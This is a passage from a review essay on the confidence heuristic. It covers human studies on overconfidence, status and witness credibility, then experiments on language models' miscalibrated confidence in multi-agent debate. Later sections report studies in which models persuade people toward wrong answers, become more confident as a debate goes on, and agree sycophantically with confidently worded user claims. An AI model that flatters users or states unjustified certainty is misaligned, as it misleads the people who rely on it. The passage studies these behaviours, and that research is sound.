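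### Putting oneself forward and pushing others aside

Overconfident people might also reach high positions without anyone mistaking them for competent. Mayoral and colleagues tested two ways this could happen. Overconfident people may try for such positions more often, and when they do, they may rely on dominance, meaning intimidation, manipulation and the selfish use of shared resources. Researchers usually contrast dominance with prestige, which is status that others freely give to people whose skill or knowledge they respect.

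In their first study, 155 American online workers answered 24 general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were of each answer. They could then apply to lead a team in a later study at double pay. Applicants would take half an hour of tests, which only 5% would pass, and those who failed would not be paid. The 55 people who applied had an average overconfidence score of 13, compared with 4 for those who didn't and 7 for the whole sample. Even a panel that chose applicants at random would therefore have been picking from a group almost twice as overconfident as the full sample.

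Applicants might have wanted the money, or been too optimistic about their chances. In a second study, with no extra pay or selection, 156 people said how much they would prefer leading a team to being an ordinary member. More overconfident people still tended to have a stronger preference for leading (a correlation of 0.30). They were also more likely to think that the leader's role reflected their own level of ability.

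For this study, Mayoral and colleagues asked people how well they had done and how they ranked. Overestimation and overplacement were closely correlated (0.79), and the researchers averaged them. This is compatible with Moore and Healy's finding that the two often move in opposite directions when a test gets easier or harder, because on any one test the same people can overrate both their scores and their ranks. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because both measures subtract a person's actual result on the same test from their estimate, so an unlucky score makes that person look overconfident on both.

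A third study looked for signs of dominance among 165 people recruited through social media. More overconfident people were slightly more inclined to prefer leading in a firm that concentrates power at the top (0.17). Participants also imagined leading a team of four that had earned a $4,000 bonus and decided how much of it to keep. The average person kept $1,365, compared with an equal share of $1,000. Each extra point of overconfidence added about $10, so someone one standard deviation above the average kept roughly $230 more. Mayoral and colleagues read this as self-serving use of the group's resources. Overconfidence alone could also explain it, since a leader who overrates her contribution may sincerely think she has earned more.

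The last study tested the question in real workplaces, with 205 employees and their supervisors. Overconfident employees described themselves as slightly more dominant (0.13) but not as more prestigious. The supervisors placed each employee on a ten-rung ladder of money, education and jobs, once for the present and once for five to ten years ahead. They expected employees who called themselves dominant to climb a little further (0.14). Overconfidence had no direct relationship with the expected climb, but Mayoral and colleagues found an indirect one, through self-reported dominance, of 0.001 rungs per point of overconfidence, or a twentieth of a rung for 50 points.

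Even this small effect disappears when supervisors, rather than the employees, judge who is dominant. Supervisors saw overconfident employees as more dominant only if they also rated them low in prestige. Yet dominance was associated with a better expected future only among employees they rated high in prestige. These two patterns came from exploratory analyses and may not hold elsewhere. If they do, the overconfident employees who seemed dominant were the least likely to benefit from it.

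## The view that listeners correct for confidence that proves wrong

Overconfident people in Anderson's groups gained status where nobody was likely to learn how able they really were. Other researchers expect overconfidence to help only until listeners discover the speaker's mistakes. On their view, listeners usually have only a speaker's confidence to judge by, so they presume it is justified. When they learn the facts, they check the speaker's claims against them and think less of someone who was sure and wrong.

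### Witnesses caught in an error

In the second experiment in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), 103 people judged two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, who contradicted each other about a car accident. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that people at first found the confident witness more credible, but favored the uncertain one after learning that both had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues concluded that people use a witness's errors to judge how well her confidence matches her accuracy.

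A hypothetical juror shows why this makes sense. She hears a witness who sounds sure of everything. She thinks it 80% likely that the witness is careful, in which case 95% of his claims are right, and 20% likely that he is a bluffer, in which case only 60% are. She should therefore trust his account of the crash at 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Then he turns out to be wrong about where he had lunch. A bluffer makes such errors 40% of the time and a careful witness 5% of the time, so the chance that he is careful falls to:

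(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 33%

The juror's trust in the first witness's account of the crash falls to 72%. Another witness makes the same mistake about lunch, but he had said he wasn't sure. Bluffers don't admit doubt, so her trust in whatever he says he is sure of can stay at 95%.

In 2008, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses to a car accident. A witness's credibility depended on whether they had shown good calibration, which the researchers define as being confident when right and unconfident when wrong. (Strictly, this is closer to discrimination than to calibration.) Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. The researchers say people start with a "presumption of calibration", assuming that a witness is well calibrated until they get evidence against it.

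*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes the confidence heuristic as an effortless habit that people may follow even when they could look at a speaker's accuracy. Both this habit and the presumption would give confident speakers more influence when listeners have no information on accuracy, so only experiments that reveal accuracy can distinguish them. The witness studies did reveal it, but they used hypothetical cases in which the researchers pointed out the errors, whereas jurors and investors often have to find errors themselves.

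### Advisers whose accuracy is easy or hard to check

Sah and colleagues therefore varied how easily people could check an adviser's accuracy. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They could revise each estimate after reading advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. In both groups, some advisers gave the right ten-pound range for each of the first five photographs, while others were two to four ranges off every time. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs, and accurate estimates improved their chances of winning a $100 prize.

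A second experiment, with 377 people, gave some participants free feedback on their adviser, gave others none, and let the rest choose whether to buy it. When feedback was free, participants in both experiments rated their advisers' credibility as follows (higher numbers mean more credible).

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time, about 95% confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
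| Right every time, about 30% confident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong every time, about 30% confident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong every time, about 95% confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Advisers who were confident and wrong got the worst ratings, as Tenney's account predicts. But people barely marked down advisers who were right and unsure, as they should have if they cared about calibration itself. An adviser with a true 30% chance of being right each time would be right five times in a row about once in 400 attempts, and wrong five times in a row about once in six. The unsure adviser who was always right was therefore much worse calibrated than the unsure one who was always wrong, yet people found her far more credible. They seem to have judged mainly by accuracy, with an extra penalty for overconfidence.

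Judging by what people said about them, confident advisers who were wrong lost more of their reputation than unsure ones, but they did not lose detectably more influence. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far people moved towards the advice. Somebody who guesses 150 pounds, reads 170 and settles on 165 has moved 75% of the way. In the first experiment, people moved 84% of the way towards accurate advisers and 54% towards inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no detectable difference.

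Confidence mattered much more to influence when people couldn't easily check it.

| Feedback in the second experiment | Movement towards confident advisers | Movement towards unsure advisers | Detectable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |
| Available for a fee | 77% | 54% | Yes |

Without feedback, people were more cautious in rating advisers than in revising their own estimates. They gave confident advisers a credibility of 3.54, well below the 4.41 for advisers whom people had seen to be both confident and right. Yet people moved their estimates about as far towards an accurate, confident adviser without feedback (89%) as with it (84%). Agents in a standard multi-agent debate also get no feedback, because nobody tells them the right answer between rounds.

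Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and a good estimate could earn at most two. Only 35% of people with a confident adviser bought any, compared with 53% of people with an unsure one. There is little point in paying to check somebody you think is right 95% of the time, but this means that people who assume that confidence matches accuracy seldom collect the evidence that would change their minds. Those who never bought feedback moved their estimates 83% of the way towards those of confident advisers and 42% of the way towards those of unsure ones, while those who did buy it moved about equally far towards both. People chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been less impressed by confidence to begin with.

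Sah and colleagues also suggest why Price and Stone's students preferred an overconfident financial adviser even after seeing how the stocks performed. Both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right about 18 of 24, but the overconfident one added about 15 percentage points to his stated confidence. When a stock rose, a forecast of 80% looked closer to the truth than one of 65%. To notice that he was too sure, students had to compare his percentages with the results over many stocks, and they had no money at stake to give them a reason to do so.

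### Groups that learn their members' real ability

In *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore asked whether people lose status when their overconfidence is revealed. If they do, the loss might outweigh the status they gained earlier, and status enhancement would no longer explain why overconfidence is so common. In three studies, they compared how people viewed overconfident individuals before and after getting clear information about those individuals' performance. They measured naturally occurring overconfidence in groups and also created it experimentally, through behavior such as posture and tone of voice.

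A person who loses status after being exposed as overconfident can still come out ahead overall. Suppose two group members are equally able, and the group rates the overconfident one 5.0 for status and the realistic one 4.5. When their scores come out, the overconfident member falls to 4.3 and the other stays at 4.5, so a lead of 0.5 points becomes a deficit of 0.2. Added up over time, the loss outweighs the earlier gain only if the period after exposure lasts more than two and a half times as long as the period before it.

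In three studies by Kennedy and colleagues, overconfident people had higher status at first. After others learned how they had really performed, their status did not fall below that of people who had judged themselves accurately, and the others still viewed them positively. The researchers concluded that the status benefits of overconfidence outweighed any drawbacks.

A study that detects no penalty cannot rule out a small one, which could add up if a group saw the same person fail month after month. Still, Kennedy's participants could see the overconfidence and did not measurably punish it. This conflicts with a simple version of the calibration view, in which people punish overconfidence whenever they can see it.

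### Whether the claim can be checked

Tenney later worked with Anderson and Moore to find out why their earlier results disagreed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, noticed that the witnesses had stated their confidence in words, while the overconfident people in Kennedy's studies had mostly shown it through their manner. A colleague who turns out to be wrong can plausibly deny having claimed to be certain if he showed his confidence only by speaking loudly and interrupting people.

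To test this, Tenney and colleagues had 444 online participants guess emotions from photographs of faces, then choose between two candidates, one confident and one cautious, as a partner for a second round. The pair's average score in that round would determine their chances of winning $50. Some participants read how the candidates rated their own performance in the practice round. The confident one said he had beaten the vast majority of people, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident one sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious one hunched and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. A repeat with 201 people used a harder task, guessing ages.

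| How the candidates expressed confidence | Chose the confident one before seeing scores | Chose him afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| In writing (emotions) | 68% | 40% |
| By posture and voice (emotions) | 69% | 67% |
| In writing (ages) | 59% | 36% |
| By posture and voice (ages) | 69% | 66% |

The participants' ratings show that punishing the confident candidate explains less of this difference than the choices suggest. In the first experiment, his rating fell by 1.6 points on a six-point scale when he had made his claims in writing and by 1.3 when he had only looked confident. The cautious candidate's rating fell by 0.6 points in the video version but not in the written one, presumably because he had predicted his own poor score. His smaller loss in writing accounts for about two thirds of the difference between writing and video, and the share was similar in the repeat. Putting doubt into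 words can therefore protect a speaker's reputation.

The written claims were also about the task, while the videos weren't, so we can't tell from these experiments alone whether the channel mattered. A later experiment separated the two factors by clearly linking nonverbal confidence to performance for some participants but not for others. Nonverbal overconfidence hurt candidates only when people could connect it to a claim that proved false. The penalty therefore depends on whether a claim is specific enough to check. An agent that reports 95% confidence in an answer makes a very specific claim, but nobody can catch its overconfidence without learning the right answer.

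The studies also measured different things. The witness studies asked people how credible a witness was, while Kennedy and colleagues asked about status, which may depend on qualities that a test doesn't measure. A team may stop trusting a colleague's estimates and still want her to chair its meetings. Tenney's participants had to make a practical decision, and about two thirds still picked the confident-looking candidate after seeing his low score. But both candidates had done badly, so participants had no reason to expect a worse result from choosing him. The finding shows that a confident manner can decide a choice between candidates with similar records, but it doesn't show that people will choose confidence over a better record.

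### People who listen to language models

People reading a language model's answers start with little evidence about whether its confidence is justified. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models from 2024 answer multiple-choice questions in five languages using expressions of doubt or certainty. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded most confidently, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs, and were about as accurate when they sounded unsure.

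To see how people respond to such wording, Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual participants difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and showed them only the beginning of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on the model's answer or look it up instead. In every language, they relied on strongly worded answers often enough to risk accepting many wrong ones. They relied even more on answers that expressed neither doubt nor certainty, so a model's answer can benefit from the presumption of calibration without expressing certainty.

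The participants did adjust for how people normally speak. Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese, where most of its expressions of confidence were weak. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation, apparently because they read the hedge as ordinary politeness. This greater reliance canceled the benefit of the extra hedging. The participants did not adjust for the model's errors, which the task gave them no chance to see.

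People can also learn about a model by talking to it repeatedly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to be persuasive. On each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 68% of the time and the answer a human argued for 60% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, they chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, while those chatting with Claude got 55% right on the questions where it argued for a wrong answer.

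Words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", predicted whether people complied. Claude used more of them than the human persuaders did, and in the statistical analysis they accounted for some of its advantage. Claude also hedged less, but hedging did not predict compliance. Nobody varied the wording experimentally, so the link between words of certainty and compliance is only a correlation. Persuaders may have used such words more often when they had a better case.

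Claude's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each quiz question, while the humans' persuasiveness stayed level. Almost all the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. DeepSeek v3, another language model, showed the same pattern. Claude's messages were also more repetitive than people's, but if the repetition had annoyed listeners, it should have weakened Claude's arguments for right answers too.

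Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers complied with Claude less after they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance was 61% after such an experience and 73% otherwise. With human persuaders, the corresponding figures were 59% and 60%. These quiz takers seem to have noticed Claude's error because of what they already knew, and trusted it less afterwards. If they had simply been more stubborn than others, they should have resisted human persuaders more as well.

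That kind of correction fails when people don't know enough to catch the errors. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Students who answered them alone got only 47% right, slightly worse than chance, though their average confidence was 64%. Other participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model. Depending on the version of the experiment, the model argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. The fifth conversation showed how much the model's record affected their trust.

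When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, rather than building gradually as a good model proved itself. This fits the presumption of calibration, although Jones and colleagues varied the models' accuracy and not their confidence.

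In another experiment, which included feedback, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also raised trust in the models more than trust in people, possibly because users expect a program to keep performing as it has but attribute a person's run of right answers partly to luck.

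## Whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

A confident peer is worth following only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. This tendency is called discrimination, and a listener can use it to choose between two agents who disagree. To judge how far to trust the chosen answer and whether to keep looking, the listener also needs calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In the experiments so far, most agents do badly on both.

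### Before the agents talk

Bertalanič and Fortuna gave their teams large-number arithmetic problems and hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics. The table shows the confidence agents reported in the first round, before reading one another's answers.

| Model | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Correlation with being right | Scores of exactly 100 |
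|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1 | 97.6 | 0.08 | 82% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.6 | 95.0 | 0.17 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 0.02 | 79% |

Qwen's confidence scores for right and wrong answers differed by 1.6 points before rounding. Most of the scores were the same number, which makes them a poor guide to whether an answer is right, though even a difference that small could be useful if it were perfectly consistent.

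If an agent gets half its answers right and states a confidence of 100 for 80% of all its answers, then at best that 80% includes every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one would then tie 60% of the time. Since AUROC counts a tie as half, the agent's AUROC can be no higher than 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, however well it can detect its own mistakes. In more than half of the Qwen teams and more than half of the Ministral teams, all ten agents reported exactly the same score, so nobody could have picked out the most confident one.

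A newer and much larger model, GPT-5.5 Chat, did little better. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three agents running this model a claim and a passage and asked whether the passage supported the claim. One agent was told to be skeptical, one to look for support, and one to check details as an expert would. Over 1,950 examples from six datasets, the AUROC of their first-round confidence was 0.535, where 0.5 is chance. Pooling the three roles and six datasets, which differ widely in difficulty, could hide better discrimination within any one role or dataset. The pooled figure is still relevant to a listener who has to compare a skeptic's stated confidence with an advocate's.

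Agents working alone on long tasks have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps and compared the agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the current step number. Stated confidence did not consistently beat the baseline. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

### After the agents have talked

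After three rounds of debate on the arithmetic problems, the Ministral agents were 98.1% confident on average and right 14.4% of the time, the worst calibration in the study. Agents that revised their own answers without reading their peers' were almost as confident, at 97.9%, but were right 37.3% of the time, so debate worsened calibration by lowering accuracy. Even the best-calibrated combination of model, questions and procedure was overconfident by 31 percentage points.

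Discrimination also worsened. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debating agents with agents that revised alone and with agents that read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. The figures show how many points higher average confidence was for right answers than for wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Read peers' answers | Read unrelated reasoning | Revised alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
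| Ministral, arithmetic | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 7.4 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 1.4 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Ministral, multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

In all six comparisons, the difference was smaller after debate than after solitary revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, which in their view inflates confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The middle column makes that doubtful, because unrelated reasoning shrank the difference about as much while giving the agents no answer to conform to. Average confidence after debate was also within 1.6 points of what agents reported after revising alone, so there was little inflation. Perhaps any long stretch of other agents' text in the prompt disrupts the already weak link between confidence and accuracy.

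Ji, by contrast, found that discussion helped a little. After the GPT-5.5 agents had read one another's arguments, the AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.535 to 0.606, which is still poor. Second-round confidence had a correlation of only 0.10 with being right, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in correctness. Its correlation with the same agents' first-round confidence was 0.69.

The agents' confidence stayed steady, which would be fine if it had been informative at the start, but it mostly wasn't. They had little new information because all three read the same passage. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from what the agents had already written, and the typical difference was small.

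In the same data, agents were well calibrated at moderate confidence but overconfident at high confidence. When they stated a confidence between 60% and 70%, they were right 62.9% of the time. When they stated 90% or more, they were right only about 58% of the time, so a listener who trusted the most confident answers would have been right slightly less often than one who trusted the moderately confident ones.

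### Confidence rises as the discussion goes on

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked agents' confidence through discussions on subjects including medicine, finance and ethics. The agents ran on freely downloadable models of very different sizes and could see one another's answers, confidence scores and explanations. Most discussions ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. Confidence rose by 5.54 points from the first round to the last when the group ended up right, and by 10.49 points when it ended up wrong.

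Groups that reached the right answer ended the discussion with 93.1% confidence, and groups that reached a wrong answer ended with 89.3%. Subtracting the gains in confidence during the discussion gives starting points of about 87.6% and 78.9%. The gap between the two therefore shrank from almost 9 points to less than 4, so confidence before the discussion was a better guide to which of these groups would be right than confidence after it.

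Several things could exaggerate the difference between the average confidence gains, which were 5.54 points for right outcomes and 10.49 for wrong ones. The groups that ended up wrong started with lower confidence, so they had more room to rise, and they talked for longer. About 39% of the right outcomes came from discussions that stopped after one round, too soon to show a gain, compared with 11% of the wrong ones. If the averages count those discussions as zero, the gains in longer discussions were about 9 points for right answers and 12 for wrong ones. Pitre and colleagues also had no comparison group of agents that revised alone, so part of the rise might come from answering the same question again.

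In this study, agents became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.56 points in discussions that ended right and 7.42 in those that ended wrong. *CRAwDAD* (2025), which had two models debate questions about cause and effect, reports the same pattern. Confidence usually rose considerably when one model persuaded the other, and it did not fall when a model defended its answer against criticism. Neither model ever stated a confidence below 60%. Still, in 577 cases the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

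### Two debaters who both expect to win

A good discussion ought to leave people surer, so a rise in confidence is not in itself a mistake. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied a setting where a rise in average confidence cannot be justified. They had models argue for and against policy motions and privately estimate their chances of winning after each of three speeches. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated estimates must average 50% across the two sides.

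| Debaters | Average after first speech | Average after last speech | Debates in which both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that could see each other's estimates | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Models debating different models were about 23 points overconfident at the start and 33 points at the end, after reading two opposing speeches. Even debaters told the correct probability moved away from it, mostly after the first opposing speech.

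The design doesn't require a judge, which is useful because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed about who had won. But without reliable verdicts, it can measure only calibration, not whether the more confident debater was more likely to win. Bluffing probably doesn't explain the models' overconfidence, since they stated nearly the same confidence whether or not their opponent could see it. Human debaters also overrate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though the students' estimates varied far more than the models' did.

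These debaters were instructed to argue for one side, whereas agents solving a problem together usually are not. Models that only read a debate behave differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of written debates on little-known scientific developments. The researchers gave some judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. After reading the arguments on both sides, every group of commercial models with an assigned belief became less confident, by between 1.2 and 8.4 points. Confidence mostly stayed level among judges without an assigned belief. Reading opposing arguments therefore does not always make a model more confident, and arguing a case of its own may be part of what does.

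Lower confidence was no more informative about accuracy. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a true belief were right 91% of the time and 87% confident, while those given a false belief were right 13% of the time and 83% confident. Accuracy differed by 78 points, but confidence differed by only 4. Developers routinely give agents roles and background assumptions, so this matters even if a model told to believe something false is only playing a part. A peer that reads "83%" has no way to tell that the assumption behind it is wrong.

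Among the people who judged the same debates, high confidence after reading a debate was a reliable sign of a correct judgment. When groups of them then discussed their verdicts, average confidence rose from 65.8% to 71.1%, while accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Discussion can evidently inflate human confidence as well.

### Whether "likely" means anything stable

An agent's words might carry information that its numerical confidence ratings lack. If a model used "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, a listener could learn what the model meant by it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets.

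They first needed a measure of a model's internal confidence. For each sentence in an answer, they had the model answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

internal confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / new answers)

If a model writes "I think the capital is Canberra" and 3 of 10 new answers to the same question name another city, its internal confidence in that sentence is 0.7. Averaging this number over all the model's "I think" sentences on a dataset gives the confidence that the phrase stands for on that dataset. This measures how consistently a model answers rather than how accurately, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

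The dictionary predicted internal confidence fairly well on new questions from the dataset used to build it, with an average error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. In many models, the same phrase went with higher internal confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so the confidence level that "likely" stands for depends partly on how easy the questions are.

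The phrases also corresponded to similar levels of internal confidence in every model, although confidence in individual answers ranged from near 0 to near 1. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked the phrases across datasets came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the sentences without a hedge, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A listener can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from its choice of hedge.

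Even this limited result may not hold in a debate, since Liu and Cohan studied models that answered alone and were told to mark their uncertainty. In a sample of 3,000 arguments from Ji's panels, how much an agent hedged had no detectable relationship with its stated confidence or with whether it was right.

### Why agents are so confident

Tuning on human ratings is the usual explanation for models' high stated confidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that this tuning biases models towards high certainty even when they are wrong. There is also evidence that scoring models give hedged statements lower scores. The explanation is therefore well supported for high confidence in general, although studies disagree about how tuning affects the numbers models report. It explains less convincingly why confidence rises during a discussion, because a model's training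 does not change between rounds, and Carro's judges became less confident despite similar tuning. If training is the cause, different training might help. Zhu and colleagues use a reward for both accuracy and calibration to teach agents to state better confidence numbers than they give by default and to make use of their peers' numbers.

Clustering near the top of the scale is well documented, but it explains poor discrimination better than it explains overconfidence. When four out of five scores are exactly 100, ties limit how well the scores can separate right answers from wrong ones, as the AUROC calculation above shows. Clustering can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ji's agents also used lower scores and their confidence was still a poor guide. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that models settle near 73% because people mean about 70% when they say "probably". Their explanation relies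 on the two averages being similar, but the average in their own experiments ranged from 50% to 83% depending on the setting and the round.

A third proposal is that confidence grows because agents keep reading the same answer in their prompts. Some growth would be justified if the peers were independent. Suppose two agents each get 70% of two-choice questions right and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 70%. Copies of one model are closer to the second case, and Ji found strongly correlated errors among the three agents on the panel. An agent that treats its copies' answers as independent evidence would therefore become overconfident when they agree.

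None of these studies isolated the effect of repetition, so this remains a plausible guess. The closest test counts slightly against it. Bertalanič and Fortuna's Llama agents had the most room to become more confident. Compared with revising alone, reading nine peers left them 1.2 points more confident on the arithmetic problems and 1.2 points less confident on the multiple-choice questions. In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, confidence rose although the opponent never agreed, so any effect of repetition would have come from the debater repeating its own case.

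The best experimental evidence suggests that confidence rises because debaters focus on their own side. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to think through both why they would win and why the opponent could win, confidence rose only 3 points over the debate (from 67% to 70%), compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other versions. This explanation also fits the judges who became less sure after reading both sides. The prompt had much less effect on starting confidence, and debaters who should have averaged 50% still ended at 70%.

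### Stronger models

None of these discussion experiments includes the strongest models available in late 2026, and the newest model tested is GPT-5.5 Chat. Results from small models, such as 98.1% confidence at 14.4% accuracy, should not be assumed to apply to the strongest ones. A model that gets nearly everything right can state 98% confidence and be well calibrated.

Discrimination does not always improve with accuracy. Within each family of models that Liu and Cohan tested, the larger ones tended to use their confidence phrases more consistently across datasets but differentiate less between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors of the 13 models, at 8 points within a dataset and 12 across datasets, but its phrases were among the least differentiated. Small errors are easy to achieve when every phrase stands for nearly the same level of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro also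 ranked its phrases the least consistently, with an average correlation of 0.32.

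## Evidence that agents yield to confidently worded messages

An agent uses the confidence heuristic if a peer's certainty makes it more likely to accept the peer's answer. A clean test would show agents a hedged and a confident version of the same message, keeping the answer and any argument the same, and count how often they switch to the peer's answer. Half of the answers should be true and half false, because confidence could also prompt an agent to check an answer more carefully. Suppose an agent accepts 50% of true answers and 20% of false ones when the peer hedges. If those rates change to 65% and 35% when the peer sounds sure, the agent is giving weight to confidence itself. If they change to 65% and 10%, it is checking more carefully.

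Every available experiment lacks some part of this design. The results most favorable to the heuristic come from experiments on matters of opinion, where no answer is true or false.

### Users who sound sure

For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into matching claims of three kinds, a plain statement, a belief ("I believe...") and a conviction ("I am convinced..."). GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to the claims, and the last two also graded all the replies for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with a user. Sycophancy rose at each step, with estimates of −0.14 for statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions on the scale of the statistical analysis.

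Nearly all of that rise comes in the step from statement to belief. But "I believe al dente pasta is better" expresses no more certainty than "Al dente pasta is better", and many people would say it expresses less. It adds a person who holds the view and might like to hear it confirmed. The step from belief to conviction better measures the effect of certainty, and it accounts for only about a tenth of the rise, though that is still large enough to detect.

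Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used a finer scale, running from "I think maybe" to "I'm certain". They added a short opinion to each prompt, once in favor of a given answer and once against it, and compared how often the model chose that answer:

score = log₁₀ (share choosing it when nudged towards it / share choosing it when nudged away)

Six models judged moral conflicts posted on Reddit, picked the better of two responses to a question, and answered debate questions. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, 0.3 that the model chose the answer twice as often when nudged towards it, and 1 that it chose it ten times as often. The models generally agreed more with nudges that expressed more certainty. When the nudge was a command, the score rose with certainty in every model. On the moral conflicts, for example, Mistral Large 3's score for commands rose from 0.27 at low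 certainty (about 1.9 times as likely to choose the answer when nudged towards it) to 0.64 at high certainty (about 4.4 times).

There were exceptions. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the opinions of very certain users, with an average score of −0.35. When the nudge was a statement with a question tagged on the end, Llama 4 Scout's score on the response-picking task fell from 0.21 to 0.10 as certainty rose.

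The scoring also exaggerates the largest effects. Mistral's highest score, 5.97, corresponds to choosing a response about 93% of the time when nudged towards it and never when nudged away. The scoring replaces that zero with a tiny constant, which inflates the result. If Mistral had chosen the response once in 500 prompts when nudged away, the score would have been 2.67. Averages that include such scores are therefore a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

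These two studies are the best evidence that models respond to certainty itself, and they include models from some of the major companies. But agreeing with somebody who feels strongly about a question of taste or morals may just be polite. The speaker in both studies was also a user, and companies train models to please users.

### Hedging costs influence, but does certainty add any?

When a model agrees with a false factual claim, politeness is a less likely explanation. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) took 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, and worded each in 19 ways, making 65,778 statements. The wordings varied in form (a command or a question, for example), in the evidence they cited, in certainty and in tone. After reading a statement, a model answered two questions: whether London is the capital and whether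 Paris is. The researchers counted it as persuaded only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. The analysis covered 16 models of up to about 30 billion parameters. For each model, it included only facts that the model knew when nobody contradicted them.

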